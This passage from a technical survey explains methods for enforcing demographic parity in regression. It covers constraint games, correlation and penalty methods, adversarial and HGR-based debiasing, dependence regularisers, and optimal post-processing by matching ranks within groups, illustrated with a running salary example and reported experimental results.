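In minimax group fairness, the regulator puts weights on errors, so the learner responds with an ordinary weighted regression. The parity player penalizes the predictions themselves, and the penalty for a prediction above a cutoff is the same whether or not the prediction is accurate. No reweighting of people's errors can reproduce this penalty, which is why parity needs the grid and the yes-or-no questions, while bounded group loss needs neither. Parity is easier in one respect, because a constant prediction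 always satisfies it, while a limit on group losses may be impossible to meet.

The randomness is also harder to remove. Averaging the models' predictions does not increase group losses under squared error, but it can break parity. For example, let r be the number of standard deviations by which a person's f* lies above their group's mean. One model predicts 48 + 10r for everyone. Another predicts 48 + 10r in group A and 48 − 10r in group B. Under both models, each group's predictions are normal with mean 48 and standard deviation 10, so both satisfy parity exactly, as does choosing between them by coin toss. Their average predicts 48 + 10r in group A but 48 for everyone in group B, which gives a KS gap of 0.5.

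Randomness can also improve accuracy when the choice of models is limited. Suppose the only models available are f* and a constant prediction of 48, and the designer will accept a KS gap of up to 0.2. Without randomness, the designer must use the constant, which has a loss of 224. Choosing between the two models with a separate coin toss for each person halves the gap of f* to 0.19 and lowers the expected loss to 166. The tosses must be separate because a single toss for everyone would, half the time, select f* with its full gap of 0.38.

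Randomness is often unnecessary for flexible models that can use the group. Wang and colleagues proved that, for their version of approximate parity, a deterministic predictor can achieve the lowest possible loss if f* has a continuous distribution within each group and certain technical conditions hold.

### Experiments with incomes, grades and crime rates

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

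| Prediction | Number of examples | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 48,842 | Gender |
| Law students' grades | 20,649 | White, non-white |
| Violent crime rates in American communities | 1,994 | Majority white, other |

They also ran it on random samples of 2,000 people from each of the two larger datasets. They trained on half the data with 40 levels and a range of tolerances, then measured the loss and the largest gap on the other half. They used linear models and ensembles of decision trees as learners, but the trees overfitted so badly on the small datasets that they reported tree results only for the two large ones.

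The method reduced the gaps substantially on every dataset. This had little effect on the loss for incomes and grades but reduced accuracy more for crime rates. Agarwal and colleagues treat both a steep trade-off and a loss limit that no model can meet as reasons to examine the data.

For grades and crime rates, the new method outperformed the most accurate linear model whose predictions have zero correlation with race. For incomes, it did slightly worse than an earlier algorithm that enforces parity at only one cutoff, even though the test measured the gap at every cutoff. The difference was statistically significant on the full income dataset. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the worse result to the shortcuts they used to fit the models.

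### Equal means and zero correlation

A much simpler approach constrains only the averages. According to *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), research on parity in regression began in 2013 with two such constraints, one requiring equal mean predictions across groups and the other equal mean errors. For a linear model, requiring equal mean predictions adds one linear equation in the coefficients, so the problem stays convex and needs no grid, second player or randomness.

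In the running example, lowering every prediction in A by 2 and raising every prediction in B by 8 gives both groups a mean of 48. The overall loss rises from 108 to 124. The shifts also achieve full parity, but only because both groups' predictions are normal with the same standard deviation.

Now suppose that the means and standard deviations of f* are unchanged, but group B works in two occupations, with an f* of 30 for half of its members and 50 for the other half. The same adjustments turn these into 38 and 58. The predictions for both groups now have a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 10, and they are uncorrelated with the group, but the KS gap is 0.34. An employer who interviews everyone with a prediction above 60 will see 12% of group A and nobody from group B.

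Matching means and standard deviations is sufficient for demographic parity when the model is linear and its features are normally distributed. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, measure unfairness by the weighted sum of squared W2 distances between the groups' distributions and their barycentre. They proved that, in this case, the sum equals the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations. Under f* in the running example, the first part is 16 and the second is 0. If the means are equal but the standard deviations are 10 in A and 5 in B, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. In the two-occupation example, both parts are 0 but the distributions still differ, because group B's predictions are not normal.

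*Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) limits the share of the predictions' variance that a linear function of the sensitive attributes can explain. In the running example, the group explains 14% of the variance of f*'s predictions (16 of 116). The measure also works for age, or for several attributes at once, without dividing people into groups.

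This limit makes the problem non-convex. Two linear models can give group A the same advantage but use all the other features with opposite signs. In each model, the other features add variance to the predictions, so the group may explain only a small share of that variance. When the designer averages the models, those features cancel out and only group A's advantage remains, so the group explains all of the variance. Komiyama and colleagues nonetheless found a convex reformulation that gives the exact optimum. Their constraint still cannot detect a difference like the one between the two occupations, because the correlation there is already zero.

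### Penalties and the price of fairness

Berk and colleagues add a penalty to the loss instead of imposing a constraint. They compare pairs of people, one from each group, and give more weight to pairs with similar actual outcomes. Their individual penalty squares the difference between the two predictions in each pair, then averages the squares. Their group penalty averages the differences before squaring, so a pair that favours one group can offset a pair that favours the other. If all pairs have equal weight, the group penalty is the squared difference between the groups' mean predictions. Both penalties are convex for linear models.

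When these penalties give more weight to similar outcomes, they don't measure demographic parity. A model that predicted everyone's salary perfectly would have small penalties, because people with similar salaries would get similar predictions. Its predictions would still differ between groups as much as the salaries do.

A constant prediction has zero fairness penalty, and in the experiments the models approached the best constant as the weight on that penalty grew. This is surprising for the group penalty, because many non-constant linear models also bring it to zero. A likely reason is that Berk and colleagues also penalised large coefficients. They chose the strength of this second penalty by cross-validation, and it rose with the weight on fairness.

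To compare datasets, they define the price of fairness as a ratio:

PoF(α) = (lowest loss with a penalty of at most α × the ordinary model's penalty) / (the ordinary model's loss)

In the running example, with the squared difference in means as the penalty, removing the difference entirely raises the loss from 108 to 124, a ratio of 1.15. Halving the difference cuts the penalty to a quarter and raises the loss only to 112, a ratio of 1.04. The ratio also depends on noise. With ten times as much noise variance, equal means would still add 16 to the loss, but the ratio would be 1.01, so a low ratio may mean only that the outcome is hard to predict.

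Only two of the six datasets had numerical outcomes. The loss of accuracy stayed low for the length of prison sentences and rose steadily for crime rates, which fits the steep trade-off that Agarwal and colleagues later found for crime. The two crime results may not be comparable, though. Berk and colleagues describe columns such as "blackPerCap" as racial shares of the population and use them to define the groups, but in the public dataset these columns hold per-capita income for each race.

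They also found that fitting a separate model to each group, which in theory can only help, barely improved the trade-off on most datasets and sometimes made it worse. Separate models overfit more easily, so cross-validation chose a stronger penalty on their coefficients.

### Fewer cutoffs, or no game at all

Some recent methods drop the grid, which *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* criticises for adding approximation error and another setting to tune. The alternative is to search only among predictors that satisfy parity by construction. These predictors find each person's rank within their group, then apply the same quantile function to everybody. This leaves an ordinary minimisation with no constraint player, and it works for many kinds of loss. Unlike the method of Agarwal and colleagues, it requires each person's group as an input.

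Charpentier and colleagues keep the Lagrange multipliers but apply them only at a few chosen cutoffs. They first train an ordinary regression, then calculate the multipliers from a second sample, which needs no outcomes because parity does not involve them. However poor the original regression is, the expected violation of parity is at most of order √(1/m) + k²/m, where m is the number of people in the second sample and k is the number of prediction levels. The final predictor is deterministic, except for a little random noise that breaks ties where the original model gives many people the same prediction.

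In the running example, their optimal predictor works like the best response to a single penalty at 45. It equalises the groups' shares at that cutoff alone by lowering predictions for members of A who are up to 3.3 above 45 and raising predictions for members of B who are up to 6.7 below it. Afterwards, 57% of each group is at or above 45. The loss is 109.2, compared with 124 for the adjustment that achieves full parity. But a quarter of group B now has a prediction of exactly 45, and if the employer moves the cutoff to 46, the gap between the groups' shares is 0.29. This approach suits a cutoff fixed by law or contract but is risky for one that may change.

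*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity in one tail, which covers a range of cutoffs. For the upper tail, people below a chosen rank keep their group's own predictions, up to a ceiling. Above that rank, all groups share the same distribution, based on the weighted average of their quantile functions. An employer who interviews only high scorers could then change the cutoff within that tail without breaking parity.

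Wang and colleagues limit a Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups, instead of the KS gap. With two groups and squared loss, this leads to explicit formulas. Each formula keeps the weighted average of the groups' predictions at every rank and reduces the difference between them, but the reduction depends on the distance. W1, the average absolute difference, subtracts a fixed amount from every difference and sets the smaller ones to zero. W2 shrinks all differences by the same factor. W∞, the largest difference, cuts off anything above the limit. Suppose the groups' predictions differ by 2 at every rank in the bottom half and by 18 in the top half, and the designer sets a limit of 4:

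| Limit | Difference in the bottom half | Difference in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 18 |
| W1 ≤ 4 | 0 | 8 |
| W2 ≤ 4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| W∞ ≤ 4 | 2 | 4 |

The W1 limit removes the difference among low earners but leaves twice as large a difference among high earners as the W∞ limit does.

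## Training against an adversary that tries to detect the group

A constraint player needs a list of groups and cutoffs before it can set penalties. Adversarial debiasing replaces the constraint player with a second trained model, the adversary, which tries to identify a person's group from only the prediction made for that person. Under demographic parity, the prediction does not help the adversary identify the group. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce images that fool another.

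The adversary gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct group. With w for the predictor's parameters and u for the adversary's, the two models play this game:

minimise over w the maximum over u of: loss(w) − λ × L_adv(w, u)

Here L_adv is the adversary's average log loss. The adversary makes it as small as possible, while the predictor gains from making it large. The multiplier λ determines how much accuracy the predictor will give up to confuse the adversary. One round of training, with step size η, goes as follows:

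1. The predictor computes predictions for a batch of people.
2. The adversary takes a step that lowers its own loss: u ← u − η ∇_u L_adv.
3. The predictor takes a step that lowers its loss and raises the adversary's: w ← w − η (∇_w loss − λ ∇_w L_adv).

Zhang and colleagues modify the third step by removing the component of ∇_w loss that lies along ∇_w L_adv. Otherwise, a step that improves accuracy can also help the adversary, and if λ is small, this help can outweigh the penalty.

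In the running example, an adversary that ignores the predictions assigns everyone a 20% probability of belonging to group B, and its loss is 0.50. Against f*, the ideal adversary assigns 29% to someone with a prediction of 40 and 13% to someone with a prediction of 50, which lowers its loss to 0.43. Training the predictor against this adversary raises B's predictions and lowers A's. The penalty pulls a member of B at 40 upwards about five times as hard as it pulls a member of A at 50 downwards, because each pull is proportional to the probability that the adversary assigned to the wrong group, which is 71% for the member of B and 13% for the member of A.

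### What an adversary at chance level proves

Zhang and colleagues proved that parity holds if an ideal adversary does no better than chance. Chance here means the loss from predicting the population share of each group for everyone, which equals the entropy of the group. If the predictions carried any information about the group, an ideal adversary would output the true probability of each group given the prediction, and its loss would be below the entropy. So if its loss is no lower than the entropy, the predictions are independent of the group.

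The test has to use log loss, because the adversary's accuracy can be barely above the baseline even when the violation is large. In the running example, guessing "group A" for everyone is correct 80% of the time, and the ideal adversary facing f* is correct only 81.4% of the time, even though the KS gap is 0.38.

Predictions can violate demographic parity even when a weak adversary does no better than chance at detecting the group. In the earlier example with two occupations, everyone in group B has an adjusted prediction of 38 or 58, and both groups average 48. A logistic regression given only the prediction cannot separate the groups, so its loss stays at 0.50. An adversary that could check for those two values would identify everyone's group. As Zhang and colleagues note, a linear adversary can rule out only a linear relationship between the prediction and the group.

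The paper also proves a result about where training ends up, but the proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own parameters and concave in the predictor's, which the paper notes is rarely true of neural networks. The method applies to regression, but the only parity experiment was a small classification problem with artificial data. Ordinary training gave the group a positive weight in that experiment, while adversarial training gave it a negative weight that cancelled the information about the group in the other feature.

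### Maximal correlation, for attributes such as age

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) shows a general weakness of adversaries that guess a continuous attribute, such as age, under squared loss. Once the average attribute is the same at every prediction, such an adversary does no better than it would without seeing the prediction. That condition implies parity when the attribute is membership of one of two groups, but not when it is continuous. Suppose an insurer charges 500 + (age − 50)² and its customers' ages are spread symmetrically around 50. A premium of 1,400 goes to people aged 20 and 80, whose average age is 50, and the average is the same at every other premium. The adversary will therefore always guess 50, even though the premium depends only on age.

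An alternative is to let the adversary transform both variables. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation is the largest ordinary correlation that any two transformations can produce:

HGR(f, S) = sup over functions a and b of correlation(a(f), b(S))

The HGR correlation runs from 0 to 1. For the insurer it is 1, because b(S) = (S − 50)² reproduces the premium up to a constant. For f* in the running example it is 0.39, slightly above the ordinary correlation of 0.37. In the two-occupation case the HGR correlation is 1, although the ordinary correlation is 0.

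The HGR correlation is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. Under parity, the predictions are independent of age, and independent variables stay independent after any transformation, so every correlation between a(f) and b(S) is zero. Conversely, suppose the HGR correlation is zero. Let a(f) be 1 if the prediction is at least z and 0 otherwise, and let b(S) be 1 if the person's age falls in some range and 0 otherwise. These two have zero correlation, so the share of people with predictions of at least z is the same inside that age range as outside it. This holds for every cutoff and every range, so the predictions are independent of age.

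Nobody can search through all possible functions, so *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) uses two neural networks, one to transform the predictions and one to transform the sensitive attribute. In every round, the algorithm rescales both networks' outputs on a batch to mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of their products is a correlation. The two networks take a gradient step to increase this correlation, and the predictor takes a step to reduce its squared error plus λ times the correlation. A sensitive attribute such as age enters as a number, so the designer does not have to sort people into bands, which could hide differences within each band.

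The networks can represent only some functions, so their estimate on the training data cannot exceed the true maximum for those data. The 2020 paper proved that, with suitable networks, the estimate converges to the true HGR correlation as the sample grows.

### Poverty, motor claims and crime

The 2019 experiments concern regression with continuous sensitive attributes. In an artificial home insurance test, floor area depended on the policyholder's age, but the relationship was curved and the linear correlation was zero. Ordinary training produced prices that varied with age. Adversarial training made the average price almost the same at every age, about 226 euros, and raised the mean squared error by about 10%.

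Grari and colleagues then used three real datasets:

- The US Census data cover about 74,000 census tracts. The model predicts child poverty, and the sensitive attribute is the percentage of women.
- The motor insurance data have 36,311 observations. The model predicts average claim costs, and the sensitive attribute is the driver's age.
- The crime data are the 1,994 communities that Agarwal and colleagues used, but here the sensitive attribute is an ethnic group's share of the population.

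They trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the error and two estimates of the HGR correlation on the test data. One estimate uses neural networks, and the other uses kernel density estimation, which smooths the data to estimate their distribution.

| Data | Training | Mean squared error | HGR, neural | HGR, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
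| Census | Ordinary | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.181 |
| Census | Adversarial | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Motor | Ordinary | 0.945 | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Motor | Adversarial | 0.971 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Crime | Ordinary | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 |
| Crime | Adversarial | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 |

The error roughly doubled for poverty and crime but rose by only 3% for motor claims. The outcomes appear to have a variance of about 1, in which case predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. The motor model started out barely better than that, so it had little accuracy to lose.

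The crime results also show how much a model's apparent fairness depends on the measure used. Adversarial training removed most of the dependence on ethnicity according to the kernel estimate, but the neural estimate is still 0.356. Some of that may be overfitting, since the test set has only about 400 communities. Grari and colleagues don't consider any of these estimates fully reliable, so they also split the test data into 50 equal groups by the sensitive attribute and compared the groups' average predictions. The mean deviation from the overall average fell from 0.353 to 0.039. Because this check compares only averages, it cannot detect differences in the spread or shape of the groups' predictions.

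In the 2020 version, the adversary examines a hidden layer of the predictor instead of its output. If that layer is independent of the attribute, so is every prediction computed from it. Grari and colleagues report better results overall, but the gains in regression were small. On the census data, the error fell from 0.526 to 0.523 and the neural HGR estimate from 0.057 to 0.054. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

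### An adversary with a limited slope

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) uses an adversary that gives each person a score instead of predicting their group. It is trained to make the two groups' average scores differ as much as possible, but its score may not change faster than its input. The largest difference it can achieve is the W1 distance between the groups. In the running example, if its input were the predictions of f*, its best score would be the prediction itself, and the group averages would differ by 10.

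Zhao's predictor turns the features into an internal representation and makes its prediction from that. The adversary sees the same representation. The predictor minimises the average of the two groups' errors plus τ times the adversary's difference. Each group's error counts equally because parity forces a large error on at least one group when their outcomes differ, and a large error in a small group can have little effect on an average over the whole population.

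Like W2, W1 limits the KS gap. If the W1 distance between the groups' prediction distributions is at most ε and no group's density exceeds C, the KS gap is at most 2√(Cε). This bound can be loose. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 and means 1 apart, it gives 0.40, while the true gap is 0.04. The bound also requires the true W1, which a poorly trained adversary will underestimate.

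Zhao tested the method on law-school data with a predictor that did not take the group as an input. The results are means over five runs, with standard deviations for the KS gap:

| τ | Overall error | KS gap |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.034 | 0.296 ± 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.222 ± 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.116 ± 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.084 ± 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.048 ± 0.059 |

Parity appears to add almost no error here, but the comparison is confounded. Zhao clipped the parameters of both the adversary and the predictor to limit the slopes, and suspects that clipping the predictor reduced overfitting, which would explain why the error fell at τ = 1. At the two highest settings, the KS gap also varied so much between runs that one run does not reliably predict the next.

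### Unstable training and the choice of multiplier

Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and warn that bad settings make it diverge quickly. In their income classification experiment, which targeted a fairness criterion other than demographic parity, they had to raise λ during training to keep the models from getting stuck in poor solutions. At step t, they set λ to √t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t.

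Regression shows the same instability. When Grari and colleagues trained against an adversary of Zhang's type on the census data, the mean squared error was 0.727 with a standard deviation of 0.264 over five runs. With the HGR adversary on the predictions, the error was 0.526 with a standard deviation of 0.042, and there was less dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute.

The multiplier λ would be hard to choose even if training were perfect. Against an ideal adversary, the predictor in effect minimises its loss plus λ times the mutual information between its predictions and the group, which is how far the adversary's loss falls below chance. The mutual information is 0.07 for f* in the running example. If the predictor can only shift each group's predictions up or down, halving the difference of 10 between the group means takes a λ of about 200, and reducing it to 1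 takes about 1,800. No finite λ removes the difference entirely, because the mutual information shrinks with the square of the difference. Measuring salaries in dollars instead of thousands would make these λ values a million times larger.

A stronger test can find dependence that the training adversary missed. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, a paper on language models, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) note that independently trained attackers can generally still detect private information after adversarial training, even with several adversaries. They encouraged the adversaries to learn different internal representations, which improved stability and reduced bias in their experiments. An auditor should also train a new adversary on the finished model's predictions, preferably one of a different type from the original.

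### A convergence guarantee, for classification

Small batches cause a further problem, because a measure of dependence is usually not an average over people. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, study a measure for predicted classes j and groups s:

D = Σ over j and s of P(j, s)² / (P(j) P(s)) − 1

D is zero exactly when parity holds. But D computed on a batch of one person is always zero, so averaging it over many such batches would never reveal a violation. Lowy and colleagues rewrite D as the maximum, over a matrix of weights, of an average over people. The matrix acts as the adversary. Because this quantity is an average, even a single person gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

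The FERMI algorithm provably converges for any batch size. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations to reach a point where the expected size of the objective's gradient is at most ε, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 32. That point may not be the best model. On income data with batches of one person, competing methods did no better than randomly replacing a model's answers with the most common class.

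The proof and experiments cover only classification. A regression model could round its predictions to a grid of levels and treat each level as a class, but rounding has no useful gradient, so the model would have to output a probability for each level.

### Replacing the adversary with a formula

A formula for dependence can replace the adversary. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar predictions also tend to have similar sensitive attributes. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that scores similarity, for each variable. If the kernels are rich enough, HSIC is zero only when predictions and sensitive attributes are independent.

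*Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) applies HSIC to regression. In its linear version, the penalty is the squared covariance between predictions and the sensitive attribute. This penalty is quadratic in the model's coefficients, so the best model can be computed from an explicit formula, without iterative training. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes a similar solution for kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear extension of linear regression.

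Like any constraint on correlation, the linear penalty misses the difference between the two occupations. A richer kernel on the sensitive attribute does not help, because a penalty that is quadratic in the predictions can detect only differences in the average prediction. A richer kernel on the predictions would detect the difference between the occupations, but the explicit formula would no longer apply.

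*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) keeps the HGR correlation but replaces its neural networks with polynomials. It argues that the networks are slow, give different answers on different runs and can overfit. If no two people in a sample have the same prediction, a flexible enough function can map every prediction to that person's attribute, giving a correlation of 1 even if the variables are independent. Polynomials of a fixed degree limit this overfitting and give the same answer every time. A restricted version that transforms only one variable at a time reduces to least squares and runs nearly 100 times faster.

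On three datasets, Giuliani and Lombardi found that polynomial degrees above about 3 added little. Degree 2 is enough to detect the insurer who charges by distance from age 50. But degree 3 gives a correlation of exactly zero in the two-occupation case, because the groups' predictions have the same mean, variance and skewness. Degree 4 gives 0.18, although the true HGR correlation is 1.

Full independence is stricter than necessary if the goal is equal average predictions. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) penalises the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. The method still trains a second network, but only to estimate those averages, not to oppose the predictor. This allows the attribute to have many dimensions. An earlier grid-based method would have needed 3.6 trillion grid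 points for a crime dataset with ten continuous demographic variables.

On that dataset and 21 partly synthetic regression tasks, their algorithms matched or beat an adversary and an HSIC penalty in the trade-off between error and this variance. The comparison favours methods that target the variance directly and does not show which method comes closest to full parity.

The Cauchy–Schwarz regulariser of December 2025 compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, define the divergence between two densities p and q as

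D_CS = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

This measure is zero only when the densities are equal, and for f* in the running example it is 0.5. A kernel formula estimates it from all pairs of people in a batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the computation.

Liu and colleagues argue that this measure is better partly because, for normal distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This is weak support, because the same is true of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and using that would amount to halving λ.

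Liu and colleagues' experiments are more informative but cover only binary classification. On income data with gender as the sensitive attribute, the regulariser reduced the parity gap from 16.5 to 2.4 percentage points and accuracy from 85.6% to 83.3%. A penalty based on mutual information reduced the gap further, to 0.7 points, with an accuracy of 81.8%. The formula could handle numerical predictions without modification, but they did not test this. *Fairness via Independence* (2024), which penalises distance covariance instead, also focuses on classification and leaves regression to future work.

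Training without an adversary still requires choosing a multiplier. In one setting on the income data, Liu and colleagues raised theirs from 0.01 to 0.05 and the parity gap fell from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but they report that raising it to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse.

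## Correcting a trained model by matching ranks

Unlike constraint players and adversaries, which change how a model learns, post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs. This suits an institution that bought its model from a vendor or cannot afford to retrain it. Under squared loss, enforcing parity after training need not be less accurate than enforcing it during training, because the right correction turns f* into the most accurate attribute-aware predictor that satisfies parity.

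The correction starts from a person's rank within their own group. In the running example, a member of group B with an f* of 50 is at rank 0.84, because 84% of the group has a lower f*. The member of group A at the same rank has an f* of 60. Since A makes up 80% of the population, both receive 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently proved that this rule is optimal. In general, it reads:

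g*(x, s) = Σ_a p_a Q_a(F_s(f*(x, s)))

Here F_s(f*(x, s)) is the person's rank in group s, Q_a gives the value of f* at that rank in group a, and p_a is group a's share of the population. The formula works for any number of groups if f* has a continuous distribution within each one.

In the running example, the two quantile functions differ by 10 at every rank, so A's predictions fall by 2 and B's rise by 8. Both groups end up with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 10. This is the same adjustment that equalised the group means earlier, and the theorem shows that its loss of 124 is the lowest possible under exact parity.

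The correction is a constant shift only because the two distributions have the same shape. If the standard deviation of f* were 5 in group B instead of 10, the correction would grow with rank:

| Rank | f* in A | f* in B | Corrected prediction | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 40 | 35 | 39 | −1 | +4 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 48 | −2 | +8 |
| 0.84 | 60 | 45 | 57 | −3 | +12 |

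Chzhen and colleagues note that an employer may pay more under the fair rule. The matched pair with market salaries of 60 and 50 costs 110 before the correction and 116 after it. The total rises because the pair has one member from each group, while the population has four members of A for every member of B. An employer whose staff mirrors the population pays the same total as before, because four people lose 2 each for every person who gains 8.

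### Why no other fair predictor does better

Noise adds the same amount to every predictor's loss, so the task is to minimise the average of (f* − g)² over all predictors g that satisfy parity. Under parity, g has the same distribution, ν, in every group. Within group s, it pairs each value of f* with a value from ν. Since W2² is the smallest average squared difference that any pairing can achieve,

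E[(f* − g)² | S = s] ≥ W2²(ν_s, ν)

where ν_s is the distribution of f* in group s. Averaging over the groups gives a lower bound for every fair predictor: the smallest value of Σ_s p_s W2²(ν_s, ν) over all distributions ν.

Rank matching reaches this bound because the best pairing for numbers on a line matches ranks. In each group, the value at rank u is replaced with the value at rank u in ν. If f* has no ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so the new predictions have distribution ν in every group and satisfy parity.

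The last step is to choose ν. At rank u, replacing each group's prediction Q_s(u) with a common prediction q gives a mean squared change of Σ_s p_s (Q_s(u) − q)². The weighted average Σ_s p_s Q_s(u) minimises this sum. These averages never fall as the rank rises, so they form a valid quantile function, and the distribution it describes is the barycentre.

The argument fails when there are ties, because people with the same f* have no order among themselves. Suppose again that group B works in two occupations, with an f* of 30 for half of its members and 50 for the other half. Everyone at 30 shares the ranks from 0 to 0.5. To order them, each can be given a random rank from that range and receive 0.8 times A's value at that rank plus 0.2 × 30. One might get 38 and another 45, although f* is 30 for both.

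The argument also works with an imperfect model in place of f*. Rank matching then finds the predictor closest to that model in mean square among those that satisfy demographic parity. Le Gouic and colleagues call this predictor the model's projection to fairness, and they also allow outcomes with several components.

### From the formula to an algorithm

An institution knows neither f* nor the groups' exact distributions, so it has to estimate both. Fitting a model requires people with known outcomes. Estimating the distributions of its predictions requires only people's features and groups, and such unlabelled data are often much cheaper. The algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues works as follows:

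1. Fit any regression model to the labelled data.
2. Divide each group's unlabelled data into two halves.
3. Compute the model's prediction for everyone in both halves and add a tiny random number, the jitter, to each. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a range as small as ±0.00001. Sort each half.
4. For a new person, compute the model's prediction, add jitter, and find its position in the first sorted half of that person's group. This gives the person's rank.
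5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these predictions using the groups' estimated shares.

Suppose the unlabelled data cover 1,000 members of group A and 200 of group B. A new member of B has a prediction of 50, which is higher than 84 of the 100 predictions in the first half of B's data, so the rank is 0.84. In the second halves, the 84th of B's 100 predictions might be 49.9 and the 420th of A's 500 might be 60.1. The corrected prediction is 0.8 × 60.1 + 0.2 × 49.9, or 58.1.

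The sorting happens only once, and each new prediction then takes a quick search through a sorted list. If the population changes, the institution can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new unlabelled data and keep the same model.

The unlabelled sample should not include people whose data was used to train the model. An overfitted model's predictions for its training data are unusually close to the recorded outcomes, so they can be distributed differently from its predictions for new people, and ranks based on them would then be wrong.

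### Parity with any model and any population

The algorithm's parity guarantee holds for every base model and every population, however inaccurate the model is. If the smallest group has N unlabelled people, the expected KS gap between any two groups is at most

6 / √(N + 1)

The bound is 0.06 for 10,000 people but 0.6 for 100, which is too large to guarantee much. But the bound is loose. With the 1,000 and 200 people above, it is 0.42, while the expected gap is about 0.1 by a standard large-sample approximation.

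The guarantee holds for any population distribution because it relies only on ranks. If a new member of a group and 100 earlier members are all drawn from the same population, and there are no ties, the new member's prediction is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. This is true in both groups, so their ranks have almost the same distribution, and the algorithm applies the same averaged quantile function to both.

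Jitter prevents ties. A small decision tree, for example, may give hundreds of people the same prediction. Without jitter they would all get the same rank, and one group could have far more people at that rank than the other.

Chzhen and colleagues also prove a much smaller bound, 2 / (N + 2), which falls to zero when all groups have equally many unlabelled people. This bound averages over the possible unlabelled samples before comparing the groups, so unlucky samples that favour A cancel out those that favour B. An institution deploys a model corrected with one particular sample, so the first bound is the relevant one for auditing it.

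### When the corrected model is accurate

Accuracy requires more than parity does, since rank matching cannot repair a poor model. With K groups, n labelled people, N_s unlabelled people in group s and N people for estimating the groups' shares, Chzhen and colleagues bound the average absolute distance between the algorithm's predictions and g*. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the largest of these terms:

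- b_n^(−1/2), the error of the base model. The better the model, the larger b_n.
- Σ_s p_s N_s^(−1/2), the error from estimating each group's distribution of features.
- √(K / N), the error from estimating the groups' shares.

The last term does not affect parity, because both groups receive the same wrong average. In the running example, overestimating B's share by one percentage point lowers everyone's prediction by $100. With plenty of unlabelled data, most of the error comes from the base model. This analysis does not establish whether another fair procedure could achieve a smaller error from the same data.

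The bound requires the base model to be reliable for almost every individual, not only on average. The chance of an error larger than δ must shrink at least as fast as exp(−C b_n δ²), where C is a constant. Linear regression, nearest-neighbour methods and local polynomials satisfy this under suitable conditions.

The density of f* in each group must also have an upper limit. Where many people have nearly the same f*, a small error in the model can move someone past a large part of their group. In the running example the density peaks at 0.04, so a prediction off by 1 changes a person's rank by up to 4 percentage points. Chzhen and colleagues think this condition is probably necessary.

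Chzhen and colleagues also assume that the density never falls below some positive level on the range of f*, because where people are sparse, a small error in rank can cause a large error in the prediction. The running example violates this assumption, since the normal density approaches zero in its tails. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th raises f* by $7,600. They concede that the assumption is strong, but they expect a milder condition on extreme values could replace it, and their experiments gave good results without it.

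### Losses other than squared error

Squared loss is a poor choice when a few extreme outcomes would dominate it, or when an insurer wants to predict the number of claims. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* shows which parts of the theorem still hold for other losses. Let f* now be the best unconstrained predictor under the chosen loss, and let C(x, q) be the expected loss from predicting q for someone whose f* is x.

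Preserving the order within each group remains optimal if the mixed second derivative of C is negative:

∂²C / ∂x∂q < 0

Under this condition, giving the higher of two predictions to the person with the higher f* always costs less in total than giving it to the other person. Many common losses satisfy it. The best fair predictor then still finds each person's rank and applies one quantile function to everybody. Only the compromise at each rank changes:

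Q(u) = the value of q that minimises Σ_s p_s C(Q_s(u), q)

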